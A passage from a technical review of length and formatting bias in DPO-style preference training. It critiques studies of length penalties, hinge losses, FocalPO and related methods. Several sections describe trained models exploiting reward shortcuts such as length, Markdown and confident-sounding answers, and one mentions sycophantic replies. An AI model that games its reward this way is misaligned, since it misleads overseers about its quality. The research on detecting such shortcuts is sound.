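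To look for other shortcuts, Curci and colleagues described answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 11 formatting features such as bold text, numbered lists and boxed results. They trained a simple classifier on these features to tell chosen answers from rejected ones and measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one. Chance is 50%, and the classifier reached 83% for an OLMo 2 pair with hardly any length gap and 100% for another pair. The features exclude length, but one of them counts LaTeX symbols, and longer solutions contain more of these.

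This shows that a formatting shortcut was available, and length normalisation doesn't remove it. It doesn't show that the trained models used the shortcut. Curci and colleagues infer from the training curves that they did. The share of training pairs with a positive implicit margin was about 27% higher for strong-weak pairs than for the original data, yet benchmark scores barely improved. They argue that chosen and rejected answers differ equally in quality in both data sets, so the extra accuracy must come from shortcuts. But the answers come from different models, and a 32-billion-parameter model may beat one with 0.6 billion more consistently than a noisy judge's chosen answer beats the rejected one. That would also make the labels easier to predict.

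They tested this more directly by increasing the number of generators without adding a judge. Drawing the answers from seven of the models already used raised the mean gain of the four models from about 0.4 points to 0.7. A wider pool of nine models, sorted into three tiers by benchmark scores, raised it to 1.0. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but most of the second improvement came from the instruction-following test IFEval, also one of the three benchmarks used to sort the generators. Better labels could therefore explain part of the second improvement.

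Strong-weak pairs often damaged the models at ordinary learning rates, so Curci and colleagues also tried much lower ones. Some of the changes near zero may come from models that training barely altered. The study scores benchmark answers for correctness and reports no win rates, answer lengths or number of seeds. It therefore can't show whether the trained models wrote longer answers or used more formatting, evidence that a claim of substitution would need.

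### Formatting on MultiPref

Ferrara and colleagues also measured Markdown use in the answers their models wrote. Annotators in MultiPref favour Markdown about as strongly as they favour length. When only one of two answers contains it, that answer wins 73% of the votes. But on the 0.5B model, DPO made answers 96 tokens longer while raising the share with Markdown by only 3.5 percentage points, which is less than the uncertainty across seeds. One possible reason for the difference is that only 26% of the votes involve a difference in Markdown, whereas 59% involve a clear difference in length.

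They trained BA-DPO again with Markdown as the declared attribute and rescored the existing R-DPO and SamPO models. The table gives the Markdown rate and the held-out gap in percentage points, averaged over three seeds. The gap is now the model's accuracy in predicting votes when exactly one answer has Markdown, minus its accuracy on the other pairs. The rates are adjusted to match the reference model's distribution of answer lengths, since short answers tend to need less formatting.

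| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 58.3% / – | 56.0% / – |
| DPO | 61.8% / 6.6 | 56.7% / 6.7 |
| BA-DPO, one θ for all | 59.2% / 0.4 | 53.6% / 3.3 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 63.4% / −3.9 | 56.8% / −3.1 |
| SamPO | 63.6% / 5.3 | 56.9% / 4.0 |

At this strength, the R-DPO penalty removed most of DPO's lengthening without a detectable rise in Markdown. Markdown use differs from DPO's by 1.6 points on the smaller model, well within the variation between seeds, and by 0.1 points on the larger one. Formatted answers are often longer, so a model that favours short answers will predict votes for them less well. R-DPO's negative gap probably reflects this rather than a bias against Markdown, since its answers contain as much Markdown as DPO's.

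The result changes at α = 0.02, the setting that cut the 0.5B model's answers to 138 tokens in a single run. The Markdown rate rose to 70% at this setting, compared with 62% for DPO in the same set of runs. Ferrara and colleagues interpret this as the pressure on length moving to Markdown, which they describe as the substitution that Lamparth and colleagues warn about.

The 8-point increase probably isn't noise, since the spread between DPO seeds is only about 2 points. However, the adjustment for length makes it less certain. The model's answers average 138 tokens, so few can be as long as the reference model's longer ones, and the adjusted rate must depend heavily on a small number of answers. The model had also deteriorated in other ways. On pairs that didn't differ in Markdown, it agreed with only 39% of the votes, well below chance.

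The penalty could also have raised the Markdown rate by changing which pairs the model learned from. Under such a heavy penalty, the model learns mostly from pairs in which the shorter answer won. If annotators chose some of these short answers partly for their good formatting, answers with Markdown should win more often in these pairs than in the data as a whole. Counting those wins would test this explanation without further training.

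A controlled experiment by the same group shows a different way an uncorrected feature can undermine a correction. In their data set of signed answers, the simulated annotators prefer woman-coded names and, on average, black-coded names. Plain DPO gave woman-coded names 96% of the probability and black-coded names 99%. BA-DPO reduced these to 55% and 61% when it corrected for both attributes. When it corrected only for gender, in one run, black-coded names stayed at 99% and woman-coded names fell only to 84%. The model concentrated on the names of black women, so the uncorrected preference for black-coded names restored much of the preference for woman-coded names.

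The uncorrected bias didn't grow in that run, so this isn't strictly substitution. But the same thing could happen with length. If annotators like headings and worked examples, which take up space, correcting only for length may leave part of the lengthening in place. This might be one reason BA-DPO removed only about half of it on MultiPref.

### A length penalty in online reinforcement learning

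Lamparth and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of a shift from one feature to another, but they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online reinforcement learning method, rather than DPO. For each prompt, the model being trained writes a group of answers (four in this experiment), and a separate reward model scores them. GRPO then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. Unlike DPO, it trains on the model's own new answers and can reinforce anything in them that raises the reward model's score.

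They subtracted λ/100 from the reward for every token and tried λ = 0, 4 and 8. Suppose the reward model scores a careful 220-token answer at 12 and a blunt 170-token answer at 10. The careful answer wins by 2 without a penalty, but λ = 8 changes the scores to −5.6 and −3.6, so the blunt answer wins by the same margin.

The model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts, with four seeds for each value of λ. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. After training, the models answered 1,000 general knowledge questions from TriviaQA and stated how likely each answer was to be right. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers. The models also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

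| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

With the strongest penalty, the model was more confident but less often right, and its confidence predicted less well which answers were correct. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty must be responsible. Lamparth and colleagues argue that reward models tend to favour confident answers over hedged ones and that hedging adds tokens, so a length penalty removes the hedges first.

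Accuracy fell much more than confidence rose. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase and higher confidence for 0.04. Cutting hedges doesn't obviously explain why the model would get more facts wrong. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the penalised model refused more questions, which they consider unlikely, or whether its reward had come to depend more on confidence. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

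The λ = 8 penalty was severe, corresponding to α = 0.08 in R-DPO's notation, with β = 0.02. At the exact optimum, each extra token would divide an answer's probability by about 55, compared with 1.05 for R-DPO with α = 0.005 and β = 0.1. GRPO usually rescales rewards within each group, so the actual pressure may have been much weaker, and the answers stayed far longer than they would be at that optimum. But λ = 4 was enough to bring the mean length slightly below its starting value, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were not clearly distinguishable from zero. On MultiPref, signs of substitution also appeared only when the penalty made answers shorter than the reference model's. Neither experiment shows that merely undoing the added length causes a shift to other features.

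A length penalty could also favour flattery. Lamparth and colleagues separately analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for model and prompt. In the GRPO runs, however, the models gave in to a user's objections about as often with the penalty as without it. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an earlier study that used a length penalty in PPO, another reinforcement learning method, where the remaining fault was excessive refusals. If a penalty does push a model towards other shortcuts, it may be hard to predict which ones.

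No raw or LC win rates were reported for the experiment, so it doesn't show whether the shorter answers were better or worse replies to ordinary requests. Calling the outcome harmful assumes that TriviaQA accuracy is the measure of quality.

### Why scores on a fixed data set cannot certify a correction

Developers often check a length correction on a fixed set of answers, for example by measuring whether the corrected reward still rises with length or how often it ranks pairs correctly. Lamparth and colleagues prove that nobody can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one using any such score, even if they know the true quality of every answer in the set. Whether the correction succeeds depends on how the features occur together in the answers the trained model writes, which in turn depends on the reference model.

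Their proof uses answers with only three features: length, confidence and quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length. In the fixed data set, the features are uncorrelated. The reference models' answers follow a normal distribution in which each feature has variance 1. Training towards a reward then shifts the mean of each feature by the sum of its correlations with the rewarded features, divided by β. Removing length from the reward takes one term out of that sum, so the mean of each other feature changes by

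−(its correlation with length in the reference model's answers) / β

Here are four reference models with β = 1. The numbers follow the proof, except that the correlations between length and confidence have the opposite sign, so confidence rises where it changes.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
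| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection |

The fixed data, the rewards and the correction are the same in every row, so any score computed from them is too. The difference shows only in the trained models' answers. Classifying the outcome therefore requires comparing models trained with and without the correction, measuring both the quality of their answers and the other suspect features in them.

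This scheme counts any change in another unwanted feature as redirection, even a decrease, so the label alone doesn't show that a model has found a new shortcut. In the published proof, the second feature decreases in the case labelled as substitution. Reversing the sign fixes the example without affecting the argument.

The proof also assumes that the fixed answers don't come from the reference model. If they do, and β is known, one can reweight them to estimate what the optimised model will write. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised model favours answers that the reference model rarely produces.

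Lamparth and colleagues found a similar failure in practice when they retested a published correction for reward models. The correction estimates how reward varies with length over a pool of answers and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But when the models compared answers to the same prompt, as developers often use them to do, four of the five now favoured shorter answers, and in three of these the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, all five favoured longer answers. When the researchers used the corrected rewards to select answers, the length-controlled win rate fell below its original level in two cases and rose in two others.

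### How much carries over to DPO

A trained DPO model is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, so Lamparth and colleagues can substitute that reward for the reward model's score. If someone corrects the implicit reward after training and then optimises a model for the corrected reward, the impossibility proof applies to any score that depends only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt, such as accuracy on held-out preference pairs or the held-out gap.

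R-DPO, SamPO and SimPO change the loss and retrain instead. For these methods, Lamparth and colleagues can still classify the outcome by comparing the models' answers, but they expect the impossibility result to hold without proving it. R-DPO is the closest to the GRPO experiment because its ideal solution is the one that a fixed penalty per token would give. However, it trains on a fixed set of pairs and may end up far from that solution. Its training also never uses a reward model's score for a new, overconfident answer. The model can learn to sound confident only if confidence separates chosen from rejected answers in the data, or if it extrapolates badly. The drop in TriviaQA accuracy is therefore a reason to test R-DPO for the same effect, but it doesn't show that R-DPO has it.

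Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and concluded that none reports enough evidence to show that its correction succeeded. They count R-DPO among five works in which true reward fell in at least one setting. That doesn't necessarily mean clear harm, since the drop in win rate that Park and colleagues saw on TL;DR at equal β wasn't statistically significant. The other 25 works include SamPO, SimPO and a related method called LMPO. Twelve of the 25 report an improvement in the trained models' own answers but don't track the other features, and 13 don't measure the change in quality of those answers at all.

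AlpacaEval avoids part of the problem because it judges answers the trained model writes. A higher LC win rate is evidence of better answers, at least by the judge's standards, but it doesn't show whether the model has also become more confident or uses more formatting. None of the surveyed works measured how confident the trained model's answers sounded. For R-DPO, a direct test would be to train models from the same reference model at several values of α, including one that just cancels DPO's lengthening, and compare their accuracy, stated confidence and formatting with those of plain DPO over several seeds.

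## Hinge losses on a half-billion-parameter model

The corrections so far all deal with length directly, through a penalty, a token count or an estimated bias. A hinge loss has no length term and stops training on a pair once the implicit margin reaches a set value. Results from a half-billion-parameter model in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (Yao, Yuan and Chen, 2025) give little support to the paper's suggestion that hinge losses make models less verbose. The proposed reason is that pairs won by length alone are easy and drop out of training early.

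### From SLiC-HF to DPO-hinge

Support vector machines, a classical family of classifiers, use the hinge loss to concentrate on examples near the decision boundary. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied it to preference pairs for language models. Their loss for one pair is

max(0, δ − log π(chosen) + log π(rejected)) − λ log π(target)

The first term, the hinge, is zero once the chosen answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by δ. The second term raises the probability of a target answer, such as a human-written summary. This keeps the model near its SFT starting point without a reference model.

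The first term compares raw log-probabilities, so it treats pairs A and B very differently. At the earlier log-probability of −1.1 per token, pair A's chosen answer trails the rejected one by 165, so the hinge term is 166 with δ = 1, the value Zhao and colleagues used. In pair B, the short chosen answer already leads by 165, so the hinge term is zero before training starts. SLiC-HF would train on pair A, which is length-confounded, and skip pair B, the reverse of what Yao and colleagues expect from a hinge.

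Summaries became much longer in the SLiC-HF experiments, which trained T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model, on the TL;DR summarisation data. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model, trained on the human preferences, compared each output with a human-written summary.

| Training | Mean length in words | Raw win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| More SFT on the best of eight sampled summaries | 28.3 | 65.4% |
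| Hinge, on the model's own summaries as ranked by the judge | 37.5 | 85.5% |
| Hinge, directly on the human preference pairs | 41.0 | 82.9% |

In the last of these runs, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer and never levelled off. The 41.0-word figure comes from the checkpoint that the ranking model scored highest. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model handled summaries written by other models poorly. The lack of a reference model could also explain the growth, because the hinge would keep pushing on pairs with longer chosen answers and drop the rest, but they didn't test this.

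Larger models also wrote longer summaries after training. With 11 billion parameters, the mean rose from 24.1 words after SFT to 36.9 after hinge training on the model's own summaries. Human raters preferred the smaller model's SLiC-HF summaries to those of an earlier RLHF model in 66% of comparisons, but they were longer, at 36.9 words against 33.0. When Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, the two models did about equally well. They don't report how many seeds they used.

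Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, put the reference model back. They replaced the log-probabilities in the hinge with log-ratios, which gives the loss now known as DPO-hinge:

max(0, m − u)

Here m is the margin, usually 1. They describe DPO as logistic regression on preference pairs and this loss as the matching support vector machine. With β = 0.1, a pair reaches m = 1 when training has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by e^10, about 22,000.

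### Equal weights until the margin

The gradient of DPO-hinge has the same direction as DPO's, but its weight is 1 when u is below m and 0 otherwise. With m = 1, the two losses compare as follows.

| Implicit margin u | DPO's weight | DPO-hinge's weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0 |

DPO gives the pair at −1 almost twice the weight of the pair at 0.5, while the hinge loss gives them the same weight. If hard pairs are those with a small or negative implicit margin, the hinge loss gives them more weight only than pairs that have already passed its threshold. Among pairs still below the threshold, it weights hard and easy pairs equally, whereas DPO gives the hard ones more weight.

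Pairs A and B both have weight 1 at u = 0.5, so a hinge can treat them differently only if one passes the margin first. The sign of the log-ratios determines which one does. Suppose training has raised the probability of every token in both pairs by about 7%, a log-ratio of 0.07. With β = 0.1, u is 1.05 in pair A and −1.05 in pair B. Pair A drops out, and the remaining gradient favours B's short answer. If training has instead lowered every token's log-ratio to −0.07, the values swap, so pair B drops out and the gradient favours A's long answer.

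Either could happen. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that DPO can lower the chosen answer's probability, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. Park and colleagues found that implicit reward barely tracks length on the training data, which gives little reason to expect pairs like A to reach the margin first.

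### Four losses for a small model

Yao and colleagues wanted a loss suited to very small models. They started from APO-zero, one of the losses that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed to control whether each answer becomes more or less likely. A preference label doesn't show whether the chosen answer is good in absolute terms. A model that usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10 may get worse if training makes it imitate a chosen answer worth 8. APO-zero is meant for the opposite case, in which the chosen answers are better than the model's own. With r for an answer's implicit reward, its loss is

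−σ(r of chosen) + σ(r of rejected)

Training always pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down, each with its own weight of σ(r) · (1 − σ(r)). This weight is 0.25 at r = 0, 0.197 at r = ±1, and 0.045 at r = ±3. It shrinks as r moves away from 0 in either direction, so an answer that has moved far in the wrong direction gets little correction. As *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains, the loss is also bounded.

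Yao and colleagues argue that APO-zero still spends computation on pairs the model has already learned. Their replacement, APO-hinge-zero, uses one hinge for each answer:

max(0, m − β · r of chosen) + max(0, m + β · r of rejected)

with m = 1 and β = 0.1. The formula is ambiguous, because the paper has already included β in its definition of r. Read literally, β counts twice, and a chosen answer leaves training only when its log-ratio reaches 100. If β counts once, the threshold is 10. For a 300-token answer, this is the difference between an average log-ratio of 0.33 per token and one of 0.033. A later passage in the paper defines r without β, so the second reading is more likely.

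Changing APO-zero to APO-hinge-zero removes the gradient for answers beyond the margin and restores full weight to answers that have moved far in the wrong direction. Comparing the two losses can't show which of these effects matters.

With separate hinges, long answers also tend to reach their thresholds first, whether chosen or rejected, because their log-ratios add up over more tokens. Suppose every chosen token has a log-ratio of 0.05, every rejected token has −0.05, and β is applied once. The 300-token answers in pairs A and B are then past their thresholds, but the 150-token answers are not. Training continues to push A's short rejected answer down and B's short chosen answer up. If the data contain equally many pairs of each kind, the two effects roughly cancel.

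The Softplus variant smooths the hinge's sharp corner by replacing max(0, z) with log(1 + e^z). This is equivalent to applying a logistic loss with a margin to each answer separately, so the gradient shrinks gradually instead of dropping abruptly to zero.

The margin-sigmoid loss goes back to DPO and cuts it off at the bottom. Apart from a label-smoothing term, which gives a small weight to the reversed label, it is

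max(0, −log σ(u) − δ)

A pair keeps its DPO weight until its loss falls below δ, after which its weight is zero. With δ = 0.1, this happens at u = 2.25. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693, so with any δ above that, no pair would contribute to training. Yao and colleagues don't give the δ they used.

### The AlpacaEval results

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for three epochs with each method and tested the models on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo judged their answers against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The paper doesn't name the preference data or report the number of seeds or the mean answer lengths. In the table, AOT compares the chosen and rejected answers as two sorted groups instead of pair by pair, and EXO is another alternative to DPO. The last column is the raw win rate minus the LC win rate, in percentage points.

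| Method | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 32.92% | 16.39% | 16.53 |
| DPO | 34.41% | 15.02% | 19.39 |
| DPO-hinge | 34.60% | 16.37% | 18.23 |
| APO-zero | 34.02% | 15.68% | 18.34 |
| APO-hinge-zero | 36.02% | 17.07% | 18.95 |
| APO-hinge-zero, Softplus | 34.10% | 12.67% | 21.43 |
| Margin-sigmoid | 31.11% | 13.91% | 17.20 |
| AOT | 35.92% | 14.96% | 20.96 |
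| EXO | 31.22% | 13.15% | 18.07 |

APO-hinge-zero has the highest win rate in both columns. Adding a hinge raised the LC win rate by about 1.4 points for both DPO and APO-zero, and Yao and colleagues conclude that hinge training appears to weaken length exploitation.

DPO-hinge's LC win rate is 16.37%, against 16.39% before preference training, so the hinge at best prevented a loss that plain DPO caused. APO-hinge-zero gained 0.7 points. Yao and colleagues give standard deviations of around 1.7 points. That is almost exactly the expected sampling error for a win rate near 35% on 805 prompts, so it probably doesn't include any variation between training runs. The difference between two models has a larger standard error, up to 2.4 points, although judging both on the same prompts should reduce this. None of the gains from adding a hinge is clearly distinguishable from chance.

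The difference in the last column roughly indicates how much length helped each model with the judge. It grew under every method, including both hinges. Compared with the matching loss without a hinge, it was smaller for DPO-hinge but slightly larger for APO-hinge-zero. The same length advantage produces different values at different win rates, so the difference isn't a measure of length, but it shows no consistent sign that hinges shorten answers. Most of it existed before preference training, so the small model's answers already benefited from their length against text-davinci-003.

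APO-hinge-zero's lead didn't carry over well to MT-Bench, where it was strong in science and the humanities but average elsewhere. Tuning may also have affected the ranking, because Yao and colleagues mostly used standard settings for existing methods and a small search guided by intuition for their own. They acknowledge that some models may have had poor settings.

### Do length-driven pairs drop out first?

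Yao and colleagues attribute the LC win rates to what they call hard-example mining. They argue that the longer answer wins in many easy pairs, and that the model learns these pairs quickly. Once the pairs pass the margin, their gradient becomes zero. Later updates then come only from pairs where length doesn't predict the preferred answer, which they say forces the model to improve its coherence and accuracy. They say that the easy pairs "in AlpacaEval" favour longer answers, but AlpacaEval is the test set, and their explanation requires this to be true of the training data.

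Their own observations contradict this account. They report that, with β = 0.1, the log-ratios rarely passed the margin, even late in training, and that most examples stayed on the sloping part of the hinge. If so, hardly any pairs dropped out, whether easy or hard. The hinge gives every pair on its slope the same weight, so it would not have selected harder examples. DPO would have concentrated more on hard pairs, unless the margins all stayed close to zero. In that case, its weights would also have been nearly equal, at about 0.5, and the two losses would have trained the model in much the same way.

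This observation concerns the hinge used in APO-hinge-zero, which requires a large change in each answer separately. DPO-hinge requires only a large difference between the two answers, so more pairs may have passed its margin. But only the DPO-hinge model failed to exceed the untrained model's LC win rate.

Other results in the paper don't fit the hypothesis well either. When β was 1 or more, Yao and colleagues saw the opposite problem. So many examples dropped out after a few steps that learning stalled. They also say they set β too high for the Softplus variant. A higher β lets more answers pass the margin, so this variant should have come closer to mining hard examples, yet it had the lowest LC win rate in the table. The high β could have hurt the results in other ways, so this is only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

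The paper also attributes both APO-hinge-zero's success and the margin-sigmoid loss's poor results to the removal of easy pairs. It explains the poor results by arguing that small models need easy pairs to learn basic language and facts. Both explanations could be right if one loss removed the pairs much earlier than the other, but we can't tell without a count of the pairs remaining at each stage.

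Yao and colleagues leave that count for future work, in which they propose to measure the share of active pairs at different answer lengths and to compare the hinge with explicit length penalties and with curricula. The first measurement would take little extra work, because training already computes u for every pair. The hypothesis requires that pairs like A pass the margin earlier than pairs like B and that the model's answers become shorter as a result, but there is not yet evidence for either.

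### SLIME and models of 3 to 4 billion parameters

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, tested a loss with a hinge on somewhat larger models. They were mainly concerned that DPO and SimPO can make good answers less likely while still increasing the margin. SLIME, their alternative, needs no reference model and adds three terms:

- a reward for raising the probability of the chosen answer, as in SFT
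- a penalty when tokens in the rejected answer become extremely improbable
- a preference term, max(0, 1.5 − Δ) · σ(−2.5 · (Δ − 1))

In the appendix, Δ is the chosen answer's average log-probability per token minus the rejected answer's. The main text leaves out the averaging. Without it, the loss would depend heavily on length, as in SLiC-HF. The first factor of the preference term is a hinge, which Afanasyev and Iov call the hard margin. The second is a soft margin that reduces the gradient as Δ approaches and passes 1. Together they give a pair a weight of 1.03 at Δ = −1, 1.19 at 0, 0.81 at 1 and zero from 1.5 onwards.

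If the log-probabilities are averaged over tokens, a difference of 1.5 is large, because the chosen answer's tokens would have to be about 4.5 times as probable as the rejected answer's, on a geometric average. Many pairs may therefore never reach the hard margin here either, but Afanasyev and Iov don't report how many did.

They used a third of UltraFeedback for SFT and the rest for preference training. Each cell below gives the MT-Bench score and then the raw Arena-Hard win rate against the baseline, the existing chat model Gemma3-4B-it.

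| Method | Llama3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 4.56 / 7.5% | 5.40 / 32.1% | 4.71 / 7.6% |
| DPO | 4.92 / 11.1% | 5.30 / 39.0% | 5.15 / 11.8% |
| SimPO | 4.22 / 7.6% | 5.72 / 25.8% | 5.03 / 0.7% |
| SLIME | 5.49 / 9.7% | 5.93 / 39.8% | 6.15 / 13.1% |

SLIME beat DPO on MT-Bench for all three models, but on Arena-Hard the two methods differ by at most about two points, and which one scores higher depends on the model. SimPO's 0.7% win rate on Gemma suggests a failed run or badly chosen settings, so it isn't a useful comparison.

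In an ablation on Gemma, removing the hinge's hard margin lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.90 and the Arena-Hard win rate from 13.1% to 12.4%. Removing the SFT-like term for chosen answers lowered them to 5.21 and 11.1%. The hinge therefore seems to contribute much less than imitating the chosen answers.

Even the small contribution of the hinge is uncertain. Afanasyev and Iov also varied an exponent in the penalty on rejected tokens. The four other values they tried gave MT-Bench scores between 5.66 and 5.86, all lower than the score without the hard margin. A modest change to the exponent thus lowered the score more than removing the hinge did. All runs used a single fixed seed. The paper doesn't name the judge and reports only that evaluation followed each benchmark's public procedure. It also gives neither LC win rates nor answer lengths, so the experiment can't show whether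 a hinge affects verbosity in these models.

### What a margin can guarantee

In *Mind the Gap*, a mathematical study of margins, Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove that, for a broad class of models, a nearly optimal training loss does not guarantee that a model ranks most pairs correctly. Their proof covers the plain hinge loss as well as DPO's logistic loss.

The proof uses a single pair of answers so similar that no model in the class can give u an absolute value above 0.01. The best possible DPO loss on this pair is 0.688. A model that scores both answers equally has a loss of 0.693, which is almost as good, but it doesn't rank the pair correctly. For the hinge with m = 1, the two losses are 0.99 and 1. Making the answers more alike can bring the losses arbitrarily close together, while the second model's ranking error stays at 100%.

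Mohri and Zhong then subtract a further margin γ from u inside the loss and derive a new bound on the ranking error, with an extra term for margins the model can't reach. In the example above, with γ = 1, this term alone is about 0.99, so the bound still allows an error of nearly 100%. A margin helps only if the model can separate the answers by a reasonable amount. They also prove that the ordinary DPO loss is sufficient when the data are finite, the labels don't contradict each other and the model can fit them all.

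Their argument for hinge-type losses concerns models that can't reach the full margin. Suppose a model ranks every pair correctly but can't get u above 1, while γ is 2. The true ranking error is zero, but the bound computed from the training loss guarantees only that it is at most 67% for the plain hinge, 62% for the logistic loss and 30% for a cubic hinge, which raises max(0, 1 − u) to the third power. The plain hinge has no advantage over DPO here.

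The cubic version does better because its loss rises steeply for badly ranked pairs. Before the shift by γ, its gradient weight is 12 at u = −1, 0.75 at u = 0.5 and zero at u = 2. It therefore concentrates on hard pairs much more strongly than DPO does, whereas the plain hinge gives equal weight to pairs at u = −1 and u = 0.5. The benefits Mohri and Zhong prove for the cubic hinge can't support Yao and colleagues' explanation of the plain hinge.

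Mohri and Zhong tested the ordering on HH with five seeds, training Llama-3-8B with LoRA. The final ranking accuracy was 71.6% with DPO, 94.5% with a squared loss and 99.7% with the cubic hinge. They don't say whether the model had seen these pairs in training, but 99.7% agreement with human labels would be surprising on new pairs. If the model memorised the pairs, it also learned their wrong labels and any preference for length they contain.

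Mohri and Zhong's main method, SA-DPO, keeps DPO's logistic loss rather than using a hinge, and requires a larger margin when the two answers differ more in meaning. On 200 test prompts, the reward model PairRM ranked the answers of a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model trained with SA-DPO above those of the DPO version 58.5% of the time. Mohri and Zhong trained with five seeds on the Argilla data, but they report no spread for this win rate, no LC win rate and no answer lengths.

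## Pairs the model ranks wrongly: more weight or less

A plain hinge loss gives every pair below its margin the same weight. Two other proposals change the weight of pairs the model ranks wrongly, in opposite directions. In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) give these pairs less weight than DPO does, because they think DPO's emphasis on them does little to correct them. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) give them more, because they think DPO reduces their weight too early. Both groups draw on Chen and colleagues, who found that DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings by the point of lowest validation loss.

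### Why DPO seldom reverses a ranking

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen answer the higher probability. A range of well-known preference-trained models scored below 60% on most common data sets. Reference models also did badly, and fine-tuning them on the chosen answers hardly helped, since it provides no information about how the two answers compare.

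The DPO objective itself would allow much better rankings. At its exact optimum, the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one equal the reference model's odds multiplied by

(v / (1 − v))^(1/β)

where v is the share of annotators who prefer the chosen answer. With v = 73% and β = 0.1, this factor is about 21,000, so the optimum corrects any pair on which the reference model favours the rejected answer by less than that. Chen and colleagues used the votes in AlpacaFarm to calculate how four chat models would rank the pairs after perfect training. Over a range of β, the median accuracy was 93 to 99%, while the real models reached 40 to 42%. The calculation is generous, because the factor is infinite for a unanimous vote and they had to replace v = 1 with a value just below it.

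In practice, training ends far from this optimum. The loss falls mostly because margins widen on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improves substantially only long after the validation loss has started to rise. In the examples Chen and colleagues inspected, the hard-to-learn pairs had much longer answers than the easy ones, which tended to have clearer labels.

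Correcting more rankings may not produce better answers. Chen and colleagues followed Pythia 2.8B through DPO training and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its answers to training prompts. Ranking accuracy and raw win rate rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while accuracy and test loss kept improving. The researchers suspect that increasing the margins too much damages abilities the model learned in pretraining.

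### FocalPO: less weight for negative margins

In computer vision, focal loss multiplies an example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the predicted probability of the right answer, so that easy examples count less. FocalPO reverses the idea. With p = σ(u), its loss for one pair is

−p^γ · log p

with γ = 0.05. The gradient weight changes from DPO's σ(−u) to

σ(−u) · p^γ · (1 + γ log p)

| Implicit margin u | DPO's weight | FocalPO's weight |
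| --- | --- | --- |
| −8 | 1.000 | 0.402 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.693 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.640 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.466 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

DPO's weight falls steadily from near 1 to 0 as the margin u increases. FocalPO's weight is almost the same for positive margins, but as the margin becomes more negative, it rises to a peak and then falls. Liu and colleagues describe the peak as close to zero, but by their formula it is at about u = −2.3, where the weight is 0.71. Every pair with a margin between −6.9 and 0 still gets more weight than a pair at 0. FocalPO therefore weakens DPO's emphasis on misranked pairs but, contrary to the paper's claim, doesn't shift the emphasis to correctly ranked ones.

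FocalPO may change DPO's weights very little in practice. For Mistral-7B, Liu and colleagues used β = 0.01, so a pair reaches u = −1 only when training has lowered the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by a factor of e^100. If most margins lie between −1 and 1, FocalPO multiplies DPO's weights by 0.88 to 0.97.

They trained the SFT version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own answers, ranked by the reward model ArmoRM. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval 2 LC win rate, the raw win rate and the raw Arena-Hard win rate, in per cent.

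| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | FocalPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.2 / 47.5 / 33.1 | 53.7 / 47.5 / 33.8 | 54.7 / 49.8 / 34.6 |
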